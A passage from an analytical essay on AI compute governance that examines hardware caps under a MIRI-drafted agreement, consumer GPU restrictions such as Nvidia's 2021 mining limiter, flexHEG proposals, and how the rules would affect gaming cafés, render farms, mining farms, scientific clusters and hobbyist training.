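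Byrnes argues that once researchers find that method, a single consumer graphics card could be enough. Byrnes also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence could take as little as zero to thirty person-years.

Estimates of the brain's computing power make this more plausible. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, although plausible estimates differ by orders of magnitude. That is about the speed of one H100 and about five times the training speed of an RTX 5090. Twenty years of human learning at this rate would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the MIRI agreement's cap on training. If Byrnes is right, many homes already have the necessary hardware, and a limit of 16 H100-equivalents gives no protection once someone finds the method.

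The usual reply is that jumps of this size are rare. No advance in language models so far has let one card replace a data centre. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 150,000 times as much arithmetic as one RTX 5090 can do in a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a single advance would have to deliver about eleven years of progress for the card to match those runs. Even the transformer, which accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, showed its full advantage only as companies trained larger models.

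That record is a good reason not to expect such a jump in any particular year. It is weaker evidence about Byrnes's claim, which concerns a kind of AI that isn't a language model. But a government that wanted to guard against that kind of AI by restricting hardware would have to control almost every gaming PC, even though nobody has found a method for building it.

### Three ways to respond

Governments could keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, they would have to start monitoring owners of a single top gaming card within about four years, and PlayStation 5 owners after about six. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable. Governments would also have to find millions of machines, and MIRI already doubts that anyone can reliably find a group of sixteen H100s.

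Restricting research into better algorithms would reduce g itself, and the MIRI agreement relies mainly on this approach. Inspectors would probably let approved training runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. The restriction's effectiveness would depend on whether governments could stop people from developing new algorithms in private, and many past innovations needed no more hardware than a hobbyist owns.

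If governments rejected both courses, they would have to treat the cap as temporary. At the rates considered here, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would give them two to eleven years before one gaming card could do the same work, plus any margin built into the original limit. That might be long enough to make progress on alignment, but governments would have to decide in advance what to do when the time ran out.

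## Building graphics cards that cannot train AI

If manufacturers redesigned consumer chips so they couldn't train AI, people could keep buying fast computers even after better algorithms had made today's computers dangerous. Plan A includes this as a fallback in case consumer production grows too much, but Astral Codex Ten doesn't explain what designers would change.

Many possible changes would only slow a card down, which buys a limited amount of time. By the same reasoning as for a falling cap, making a card s times slower delays any given training result by

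ln s ÷ ln g years.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which is MIRI's figure, algorithmic progress offsets a halving of a card's speed in less than eight months. It offsets a hundredfold slowdown in 4.2 years, or in 11.4 years if efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 each year.

### What Nvidia already holds back

Nvidia already restricts its gaming cards for commercial reasons. It earns far more from a customer who buys a data-centre chip, and IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* describes gaming cards as potential substitutes for those chips in some heavy computing work.

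One way to restrict a gaming card is to slow some kinds of arithmetic. The RTX 5090 does 16-bit arithmetic at half speed when it keeps the accurate running totals that training usually needs, but the RTX PRO 6000, built on the same chip, does not slow down. Gamers lose little, because the neural networks in games can work with less accurate totals. Nvidia's gaming cards also do 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed, which affects some scientific work but not games.

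The missing card-to-card link and the licence terms against data-centre use also keep the two markets apart. When Nvidia added those terms in 2017, it made an exception for blockchain processing. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention customers who breached the terms by buying large numbers of gaming cards and connecting them for AI training. They suggest that chip companies might welcome built-in monitoring because it would help them keep each product to its intended market.

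### Slower arithmetic and less memory

The most direct approach is to slow down the tensor cores, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D for China. A much larger cut would affect games that rely on neural networks, and would still leave the rest of the chip free to train. The RTX 5090's 21,760 ordinary processing units each do two operations per cycle, at about 2.4 billion cycles per second:

21,760 × 2 × 2.4 billion ≈ 105 TFLOP/s.

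The tensor cores manage 209.5 TFLOP/s in the usual kind of training. Removing them completely would only halve the card's training speed, because the ordinary units can do the same work about half as fast. Compared with the card's fastest 8-bit arithmetic, the speed would fall eightfold, which is equivalent to 1.9 years at MIRI's rate. Slowing the ordinary units as well would make the card worse at rendering games.

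Nvidia could instead keep the tensor cores fast for low-precision numbers and running totals, but make them very slow for the higher-precision arithmetic that works better for training. This would spare games, but AI developers have been learning to train at lower precision. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers and used software to correct for imprecise running totals.

**Less memory** limits the size of the model a card can train. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a 32 GB card has room for roughly two billion parameters and an 8 GB card for roughly 500 million. Cutting memory would also hurt people who play games at high resolution, edit video or render large scenes, and it would stop hobbyists from running many existing models.

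Software can ease the card's memory limit by keeping most of the data in the computer's main memory and moving it to the card in pieces. The *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues, *MegaTrain*, on training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. Such methods don't make the arithmetic faster. Training a model of that size on two trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some 360 years on an RTX 5090 running at half its peak training speed. A home computer would therefore still be too slow for a large training run, even if memory were no longer a limit.

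### Links and lists of permitted partners

Leaving out fast links between cards makes it harder to split a large model among them. Gamers hardly notice, since few recent games can use more than one card, but some people who render films would like to combine the memory of two.

The restriction has weakened as ordinary connections have improved. Counting both directions, the direct link on the RTX 3090 carried about 112 GB/s, while the standard slot that connects an RTX 5090 to its computer carries about 126 GB/s, although data for another card may have to pass through main memory. Manufacturers could narrow the slot connection too, but games load textures through it. In 2021, AMD gave its RX 6600 XT a connection half the usual width, which TechSpot (2021) counted among the card's drawbacks.

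In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a more selective control for AI chips. Each chip would have a list of the other chips it may connect to, enforced by the hardware, so a group of chips could grow no larger than its list. Laboratories could still use small clusters, but would need a new list whenever they replaced a broken chip or bought a used one.

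Such a list would work less well for a gaming card. Data-centre chips can encrypt what they send to one another so that only a permitted partner can read it. But a gaming card has to send pictures to a monitor and readable results to an ordinary computer, and it cannot control where the computer sends them next.

### Metered use

Aguirre also proposes licensing a chip for a set amount of training or inference, after which the user would need new permission. The authority could shut a model down by not renewing the licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar system called offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it has a valid cryptographic licence.

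A meter could separate gamers from AI developers by blocking long training runs while leaving short jobs alone, but its allowance would have to be large enough for people who play a lot. If it permitted four hours a day at full speed, the owner of an RTX 5090 could still train for those four hours, and would reach the MIRI agreement's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about nine years instead of a year and a half. Algorithmic progress at MIRI's rate would offset that sixfold slowdown in about 1.6 years. The allowance would also run out partway through an overnight film render.

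The allowance would also have to shrink as algorithms improved, and somebody would have to keep issuing licences for as long as people used the cards. If the issuer closed down or its servers failed, owners could lose the use of cards they had paid for.

### The mining limiter of 2021

Firmware or drivers can also detect a forbidden kind of work and slow the card down. Nvidia tried this in 2021 to make its gaming cards less attractive to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned Ethereum by running one fixed calculation over and over, and graphics cards were good at it. According to the hardware site TechPowerUp, miners and resellers bought about 25 percent of the latest graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, or roughly 700,000.

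*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced a mining limiter for the RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February. Nvidia's drivers would detect features of the Ethereum calculation and reduce mining speed by about 50 percent. At the same time, Nvidia introduced CMP, a separate line of mining cards that could not display graphics.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed Nvidia's fastest mining card at 86 million calculations per second and 320 watts. An unrestricted RTX 3080, a gaming card, reached 98 million at 224 watts. The limiter would halve the gaming card's speed to 49 million, well below the mining card's, so it also helped Nvidia sell a new product.

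In May the company extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, and had its partners mark the boxes "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards already bought would keep their full speed. The revised cards also had firmware that would not work with drivers too old to contain the limiter, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

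Limited and unlimited versions of the same card soon had very different prices. In August 2021 TechSpot found limited RTX 3060 Ti cards selling on eBay for around $850, while unlimited ones cost at least $1,250. Limited RTX 3080 cards sold for $1,400 to $1,500, and unlimited ones for over $1,800. The two versions ran games equally fast, so a gamer could save hundreds of dollars by buying the limited one.

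The limiter's overall effect on prices is harder to determine. The average price of an RTX 3060 Ti fell from $1,012 in July to $866 in September, as more cards with the limiter reached shops. AMD's RX 6700 XT, which had no limiter, rose from $733 to $881 over the same period. But Nvidia was also shipping more RTX 3060 Ti cards, and the average price of an RTX 3080 rose slightly even though most new ones had the limiter. In September, TechSpot credited the limiter with reducing some prices, but found that Nvidia's current cards still sold for an average of 107 percent above their list prices and concluded that prices followed mining profits.

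The separate mining cards sold well only for a short time. In its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* of May 2021, Nvidia reported $155 million of sales and forecast $400 million for the following quarter. By the quarter that ended in January 2022, sales had fallen to $24 million, from $105 million a quarter earlier, according to Finance Magnates' *Nvidia Financial Report Released, Strong Results, -77% in Crypto Mining Chips Revenue*. Nearly all of Nvidia's new desktop gaming cards had the limiter by then. Even so, Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand, so it could not say how many of its cards were going to miners.

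On 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped using mining to verify transactions. Card prices were already falling. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* found an average drop of 6.9 percent across the then-current generation. Miners had also long since found ways around Nvidia's limiter. About a month after Ethereum's change, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter and did not mention the removal in its release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the new driver on an RTX 3080 Ti and found that mining speed on a related currency rose from 75 to 103 million calculations per second.

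Nvidia had advantages in 2021 that a government restricting AI training would lack. Its engineers had to recognise only one calculation, whose rules were public and rarely changed. Training can involve many kinds of model, data and software, and developers invent new ones every year.

Miners were also easy to discourage, because they worked for profit. If a card earned $6 a day and used $1 of electricity, halving its speed would cut the profit from $5 to $2. Someone trying to build a dangerous AI system may not care about daily profit, and can make up for the lost speed by waiting twice as long or buying twice as many cards.

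### Games and training use the same cores

Both of Wuebbling's announcements mentioned DLSS, Nvidia's technology for improving game graphics with AI, among the features that made the cards worth buying for games. With DLSS, a game can draw each frame at a low resolution and have a neural network fill in the missing detail. Newer versions can also generate extra frames between the ones the game draws. These networks run on the tensor cores, so disabling the cores would take away features that many gamers have paid for.

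Gamers never need to train the networks, because Nvidia has already done so. The card only runs them. Unfortunately, running and training a network involve almost the same arithmetic. In a typical layer, the card multiplies a grid of inputs, X, by a grid of parameters, W:

Y = XW.

The result, Y, goes to the next layer. Training does this too, and then works backwards to find out how each number contributed to the error. If G is the grid of errors for Y, the card calculates

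XᵀG and GWᵀ,

where the small T means that the grid's rows and columns have changed places. XᵀG gives the corrections to the parameters, and GWᵀ passes the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network once, but all three steps are matrix multiplications. A tensor core that can do the first can do the others.

Designers could look for other differences between gaming and AI training. Games run small neural networks in short bursts. If a game shows 120 frames a second and its network takes one millisecond per frame, the tensor cores are busy only 12 percent of the time. A card could allow such bursts but prevent continuous use, which would cut the tensor cores' training speed from 209.5 to about 25 TFLOP/s. This limit would also slow down video editors, 3D artists and hobbyists who run chatbots at home.

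Another option is for the tensor cores to accept only networks with a digital signature from an approved organisation. Many phones already run only approved operating systems, a comparison Aguirre makes for AI chips. Nvidia could sign its own game networks, but independent game developers, researchers and makers of rival graphics software would need permission from Nvidia or a government to use the fastest part of the card.

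Either design could let a card run small networks and keep the tensor cores from doing much training. But the ordinary processing units would still provide 105 TFLOP/s, and restricting those would slow down nearly everything in a game. A top gaming card would therefore probably be about half as good at training and much worse at AI work in general. Combined with less memory and no fast links, this would make home-built clusters more awkward, but a single card could still be used for training.

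Phones may be easier to redesign. Many have a separate processor for neural networks, built mainly to run trained networks using low-precision numbers. Their graphics processors can train small models but are slow, and a phone can't get rid of much heat. That suits Plan A, which discusses phones and laptops in general. A gaming PC is the hardest consumer machine to restrict because its owner has paid for fast, flexible arithmetic.

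### Controls designed for data centres

Most proposals for building controls into hardware avoid this problem by leaving gaming cards alone. Aguirre proposes capping the computation behind any AI system's output at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and requiring developers to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The 10¹⁸ FLOP/s reporting threshold is almost 4,800 times the speed of an RTX 5090.

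Aguirre admits that faster hardware would bring smaller clusters, or even individual GPUs, under the limits. At the recent growth rate of 28 percent a year, a top gaming card would take about 34 years to reach the reporting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If governments also cut that level to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, the card would reach it in just over six years.

The most elaborate design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. All data entering or leaving would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it. Governments could use the system to limit the size of a training run or the number of connected chips, or to require a licence for large jobs. If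 someone tried to open the case, the system would erase its secret keys and destroy the chip by burning out tiny fuses.

Security hardware that destroys a chip when it detects tampering would be more practical in a data centre, where staff rarely take chips apart. Owners of gaming cards clean them, replace their fans and repair them, and a false alarm would destroy a card that costs $5,090. The hardware would also raise the price of a cheap card by a larger percentage than that of a $30,000 AI chip. Petrie and colleagues were building a prototype for under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor.

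*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a later report for the British research agency ARIA, separates controls built into new chips from hardware added to existing ones and from changes to firmware or software. Technicians could add hardware to chips in a few thousand data centres, but they could hardly do so in hundreds of millions of home computers. For cards already sold, that leaves changes to firmware or software, the approach Nvidia took with its mining limiter.

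O'Gara and colleagues also direct their proposals at frontier developers, and consider this more feasible and desirable than governing start-ups and academics. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Controls on these chips alone would affect few people outside AI, but that advantage disappears once the rules cover consumer chips.

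### How soon redesigned chips could arrive

Aguirre thinks the relevant AI chips already have the security features needed for a first version of his controls. Petrie and colleagues expected development to take several years and were unsure how secure the result would be. The estimates differ mostly because Petrie and colleagues want protection that even a government couldn't break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) still described ways to develop the system and the problems that remained.

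The plans for international agreements don't require such chips at the outset. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Data centres could use cruder kill switches until chips have the cryptographic controls that Plan A calls for. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and develop tamper-resistant mechanisms later. Their monitoring would first determine whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. If that requires an inspector in a data centre, a driver on a home computer is unlikely to do it reliably.

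Redesigned consumer chips would also spread slowly, since people keep their old ones. If a new design took three years and owners then replaced a fifth of their cards each year, about half of all cards would still be unrestricted six years after the decision. Algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would by then need 729 times less computing power. At the slower rate of 1.5 times a year, they would need about 11 times less.

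### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia publicly opposes controls that would let someone else switch off its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). Chinese regulators had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its AI chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025), so the company had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers.

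Reber argues that a built-in kill switch is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. It would also be a single point of failure in machines such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. His main precedent is the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with a government backdoor, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. He says a kill switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He rejects the comparison with software that lets people erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that software.

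This is a strong objection to metered licences and remote shutdown, but it doesn't apply to permanent limits such as slower arithmetic or missing links between cards, which give an attacker nothing to switch on. Nvidia uses such limits itself. Its mining limiter also restricted what owners could do with their cards, though Nvidia announced it in advance and nobody could use it to turn a card off.

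Petrie and colleagues try to address the security concern by making their design open source and preventing it from sending information without the owner's permission. Several parties would have to sign each change to the rules, so no single government could impose one. But a chip might stop working if its owner did not install an approved update every three months or so, and parties that refused to sign updates could then disable chips worldwide. To prevent this, the design would let owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. That would protect owners from new restrictions, but it would also stop governments from tightening the rules on those chips as algorithms improved.

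Some owners object to any such control, however secure. The Astral Codex Ten reader who runs old server hardware at home was "especially scared" of the plan to modify consumer chips, and did not want a machine that limited what its owner could do. Under Plan A, this reader might still be able to buy one of some ordinary chips sold with permits, much as buyers in 2021 could pay extra for a card without the mining limiter.

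## Games, rendering, mining and science on the same chips

Most people who own fast graphics hardware use it to play games, render films, mine cryptocurrency or run simulations, and never train an AI model. The MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents has no exception for any of these uses.

The next table applies that limit to six hypothetical installations of ordinary size. The figures are rough calculations from manufacturers' specifications. The last column uses 16-bit training speed instead of TPP.

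| Installation | Chips | Combined TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC | 1 RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Internet café | 150 RTX 5060 | 184,200 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| The same café after an upgrade | 150 RTX 5070 | 296,400 | 18.7 | 9.4 |
| Small render farm | 40 RTX 5090 | 268,160 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| Mining farm | 112 RTX 3090 | 254,240 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
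| University simulation cluster | 64 A100 | 319,488 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

Only the university exceeds the limit by both measures. But the agreement counts TPP, so the upgraded café, the render farm and the mining farm would exceed the limit too. Scher and colleagues call a cluster's combined TPP its "effective" capacity, although this total doesn't account for slow connections or limited memory.

### Gaming PCs

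Few gamers own anything as fast as an RTX 5090. Valve (2026), which runs the online game shop Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. The table shows the five most common desktop cards in September, followed by the two fastest.

| Card | Share of surveyed computers | TPP | Cards needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 5.86% | 1,976 | 129 |
| RTX 5060 | 4.20% | 1,228 | 207 |
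| RTX 5060 Ti | 3.87% | 1,518 | 167 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.72% | 968 | 262 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.54% | 815 | 311 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.65% | 5,285 | 48 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.38% | 6,704 | 38 |

September was unusual because the RTX 5070's lead coincided with a jump in users whose language was Simplified Chinese, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). By November the card's share was 3.68 percent, barely ahead of the RTX 3060 at 3.57 percent. The survey also covers only Steam users who agree to take part. Whatever the card's share, a household with three RTX 5070 PCs would have less than 0.4 H100-equivalents.

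A LAN party, where people bring their own PCs to a hall and play together for a weekend, could exceed the limit with 129 RTX 5070s. The draft does not specify how long chips must be in the same place before they count as a cluster. It also requires governments to give the inspectorate 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. The wording does not exclude visitors carrying gaming PCs, though the drafters surely don't have them in mind.

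The definition of an AI chip could also affect future gaming cards, because Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. If gaming cards count as AI chips, Nvidia and AMD might not be allowed to design better ones, even though gamers at home could keep their old cards without reporting them.

### An internet café with 150 PCs

Internet cafés with a hundred or more gaming PCs are common in China and South Korea. A café with 150 RTX 5060s would have 11.6 H100-equivalents, which is under the limit. Replacing them with RTX 5070s, the most common card on Steam, would bring it to 18.7 and make it a covered chip cluster, even if the owner upgraded only to keep up with new games.

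Someone could buy 92 RTX 5070s and 58 RTX 5060s and stay just below the limit. But an owner who had already bought 150 RTX 5070s when the agreement took effect could not swap some for RTX 5060s to get below it, because Article V forbids rearranging chips so that a covered cluster no longer counts as one.

The co-location test applies to the café because all the PCs are in one building. Dropping that test would not help, because the bandwidth test adds up the connections between separate machines. With ordinary one-gigabit network ports, 150 PCs have a total bandwidth of up to 150 gigabits per second, six times the threshold of 25.

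It is much less clear whether the café's cards are AI chips. The definition begins with chips "designed primarily for AI computations", which describes an H100 but not an RTX 5070. However, its list of examples includes GPUs without qualification. A covered cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, so on a literal reading the café could be a networked cluster even if none of its cards were AI chips.

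Monitoring the café would do little for safety. Its 150 cards could train at a combined 9,260 TFLOP/s or so. At half that speed, running day and night with no customers, they would take nearly seven years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, and almost certainly far longer because each card has only 12 GB of memory and the network is slow.

The café would also be the hardest of these businesses to move to a data centre. Customers have to sit near the screen, so if the cards were moved, the café would have to stream every picture over the internet, as a cloud-gaming business does. Players of fast games would notice the delay.

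### Render farms

To render an animated film, a computer calculates how light travels through a three-dimensional scene for every frame. A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames, and at one hour per frame a single card would need almost 15 years. Forty cards could finish in 135 days, because each can work on a different frame without exchanging data with the others.

A render farm of ten servers with four RTX 5090s each would come to 16.9 H100-equivalents. It would exceed the limit by only three cards, but under Article V its owner could not simply remove three after the agreement began. Rendering is easy to do remotely, and many studios already rent machines in data centres. The main drawbacks for them would be rent, slower transfers of large files and the risk that someone leaks an unreleased film.

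The definition may also cover the ordinary server processors that large film studios have traditionally used for rendering, because some of these now have matrix-multiplying units. Intel's 56-core Xeon Platinum 8480+ can do 2,048 eight-bit operations per core in each cycle, or about 229 trillion a second at its base speed of two billion cycles a second. That gives it a TPP of about 1,835, nearly as much as an RTX 5070. Seventy servers with two such processors each would together exceed the limit, even with no graphics cards.

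### Mining farms

Bitcoin miners use specialized chips rather than graphics cards. These chips can calculate only SHA-256, the function that Bitcoin uses to secure its records. SHA-256 uses additions, bit shifts and logical operations on whole numbers, but no multiplication, so the chips have a TPP of zero and nobody could program them to train a model. A warehouse with ten thousand of these machines would therefore not be a covered cluster.

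The agreement would still affect sales of Bitcoin machines. Its trade rules apply to every chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including all recent mining chips. Members could sell these chips to each other freely, but would need authorisation to sell them to non-member countries.

Ethereum mining was different. Until September 2022, miners used graphics cards to look up pieces of a data file several gigabytes in size, and memory speed mattered far more than arithmetic. Each attempt at the puzzle needed 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total. An RTX 3090 reads 936 GB per second, so it could make about

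936 billion ÷ 8,192 = 114 million attempts per second.

That is close to what miners achieved in practice. The tensor cores did nothing, yet they account for the card's whole TPP score.

A mining farm with fourteen open frames of eight RTX 3090s each would be 0.3 percent above the limit. One fewer card would put it below, but the agreement counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. It also bans selling parts from broken chips without permission. Miners often sell their old cards to gamers, and the owner of a covered farm would need approval for each transfer.

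Farms like this are much rarer now. The currencies that people still mine with graphics cards earn far less than Ethereum did, and some mining companies have moved into AI. CoreWeave, now a large company that rents out AI chips, began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner. Core Scientific, which mines Bitcoin, agreed in 2024 to host CoreWeave's chips. A Bitcoin company that makes this change can reuse its land, buildings and electricity supply, but it needs entirely different computers. Its electricity use might hardly change, so inspectors would have to look for deliveries of new chips.

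### Scientific simulation

Unlike gamers and miners, many scientists use the same chips as AI companies, partly because their work needs high precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 that the computer can represent is about 1.001. If a simulation starts at 1 and adds 0.0004 a thousand times, the answer should be 1.4, but the computer rounds each result back to 1. With 64-bit numbers, the gap after 1 is about 0.0000000000000002, so the same additions give the right answer to many decimal places.

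Rounding errors like this matter in models of climate, aircraft and chemical reactions, which may take millions of small steps or depend on tiny differences between large numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better because their answers depend on many parameters together and training can correct for some of the error.

An RTX 5090 reaches about 1.6 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 9.7 for the older A100 without using its tensor cores. A university with 64 A100s would need about 380 RTX 5090s to match their 64-bit speed. Even if the university bought the A100s for simulation, the cluster would also be well suited to training AI, and the agreement would cover it under any reasonable reading.

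AI chips and scientific chips may be diverging. Nvidia's B300, an AI chip released in 2025, reaches only about 1.2 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, less than a gaming card. If this continues, inspectors will more easily recognise machines that laboratories bought for simulation, but older chips that do both jobs well will stay in use for years.

Not all science needs 64-bit numbers. The European weather centre ECMWF switched its main forecasts to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021. Folding@home also does most of its work in 32 bits, with higher precision for a few steps where errors would build up, so volunteers can use ordinary gaming cards. Each volunteer's computer simulates its own piece of a protein's movement and sends back the result, without exchanging data with other volunteers. It is unclear whether this counts as performing a workload "together" under the joint-workload test.

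Scher and colleagues are more explicit about the largest scientific machines, listing "every supercomputer" among their examples of covered clusters. Japan's Fugaku, which researchers use for weather, medicine and engineering, has 158,976 processors and no graphics cards. Each processor can reach about 13.5 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the machine is equivalent to roughly 2,170 H100s. Including Fugaku makes sense for a rule about computing speed, but it suggests that a cluster can be covered without containing AI chips. Article V of the agreement suggests the opposite, because it refers to the contents of covered clusters as "these AI chips".

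### How inspectors would tell AI from other work

Covered clusters could continue their non-AI work. Article VII requires continuous checks on how owners use their chips, and allows the inspectorate to use methods including cameras, sensors and on-site inspectors. The cost of each method depends heavily on the kind of work.

Owners could declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. This suits render farms because the same scene and settings should produce almost the same picture, though the studio would have to show inspectors its unfinished film. Simulations are harder to repeat exactly. Many processors working together may add numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding, and in a chaotic system such as the weather those differences grow. Inspectors could rerun a short stretch from a saved point, but a drug company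 might object to handing over the molecule it was studying.

Owners can almost prove that their cards are mining, because other computers can quickly check the results. The results from 112 RTX 3090s mining an Ethereum-style currency should show about 12.8 billion attempts a second. Using half the cards for AI would halve that rate. The owner could hide the drop by renting mining power elsewhere, so inspectors would need to measure the results at the site.

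Rerunning a game to check that a card was used for it wouldn't work, because the game depends on what each player does. Measuring electricity wouldn't reliably distinguish gaming from AI training, since an RTX 5070 can draw about 250 watts in a demanding game or in training. A gaming café's best evidence that its cards were running games would be the customers in its seats. Tamper-proof cameras could record them, but the customers might reasonably object.

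The inspectorate could also limit the precision of a chip's arithmetic. This would work very well for the university's A100s if they ran only 64-bit simulations. They could then train at only about 1,250 TFLOP/s in total, or 1.3 H100-equivalents instead of 20.2. But a protein simulation that could use 32-bit numbers would run at about half speed, and colleagues who use neural networks to analyse their data would lose most of the machine's value. Precision limits are of little use for gaming cards, because games and renderers rely on 32-bit arithmetic, in which an RTX 5070 can still train at half its usual speed.

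Limiting connection speeds would be a better way to restrict most of these installations. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model. Gamers and miners need very little, and a render farm could use a one-gigabit network if it accepted a wait of nearly three minutes to load a 20 GB scene. The university might be able to keep running simulations that fit on one chip. A weather model divided among many chips would run much more slowly, because each chip has to send its neighbours data from the edge of its region after every step.

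Limiting the chips' speed would be the crudest remedy. The café could get below 16 H100-equivalents by running its cards about 15 percent slower, but its customers would get fewer frames per second. The draft allows such limits inside a declared cluster, but does not say that a slowed cluster would no longer be covered.

Under Article IV, the inspectorate could allow large training runs for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses that it considers safe. These exemptions would help a hospital that wanted to train a model to read scans. But they apply only to training and would not exempt anyone's chips from the rules on clusters, so they would not help the café or the mining farm, which don't train models.

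Lighter checks are the most realistic help for operators of gaming, rendering, mining and scientific clusters. Article VII of the agreement lets the inspectorate adjust its methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive its other work is. A gaming café might need only a sealed network switch and occasional visits, while a former AI laboratory would have inspectors in the building. The drafters mainly discuss sensitive cases, such as military and intelligence computers, which could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. They admit that treating clusters differently could weaken support for the agreement if people thought the differences were unfair.

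If the inspectorate decided that no available method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the machines off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The draft sets no deadline for finding a better method and provides no compensation for the downtime. A university could perhaps move its work to a national computing centre, but a café would have to close or replace its graphics cards.

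## What hobbyists and small laboratories could still train

The MIRI agreement would limit the total FLOP that hobbyists and laboratories could use to train models, as well as the chips they could use. It would require approval for training above 10²² FLOP and ban new training runs above 10²⁴ and further training of existing models above 10²³. Whether an owner could train a model within those limits depends on the model's size and the amount of data.

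### From operations to models

The European Commission (2025) gives a common approximation for large language models of ordinary design in its guidelines on the AI Act:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the total FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error takes about four more.

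A widely used rule of thumb is that 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of arithmetic. Then D = 20P, so C = 120P² and

P = √(C ÷ 120).

This gives about 9 billion parameters for 10²² FLOP and about 91 billion for 10²⁴. Many developers use far more data than the rule calls for, because a small model trained on more data takes less compute to run. The table therefore adds a column for 2,000 tokens per parameter.

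| Training FLOP | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter | Model size at 2,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval needed above this) | 9.1 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 10²⁴ (banned above this) | 91 billion | 9.1 billion |

The Commission's examples are closer to the last column. It lists eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, each trained with between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Under the MIRI agreement, the developers of all eight would have needed approval, even though most are small enough to run on a phone.

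### How long the training takes

An RTX 5090 running at 40 percent of its training speed would take 3.8 years to perform 10²² FLOP. Its 32 GB of memory would also be too little for ordinary training of a 9-billion-parameter model, which needs about 146 GB.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, estimated how long such training takes on hardware that academics have. They timed a few training steps on each machine using different ways of saving memory, then multiplied the shortest time per step by the number of steps in the full run. Two of the models they tested fall on either side of the approval threshold. Training Pythia-2.8B takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training Pythia-6.9B takes about 1.2 × 10²².

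| Hardware | Pythia-2.8B, days | Pythia-6.9B, days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 RTX 3090 | 1,515 | Not feasible |
| 4 RTX 3090 | 485 | 1,769 |
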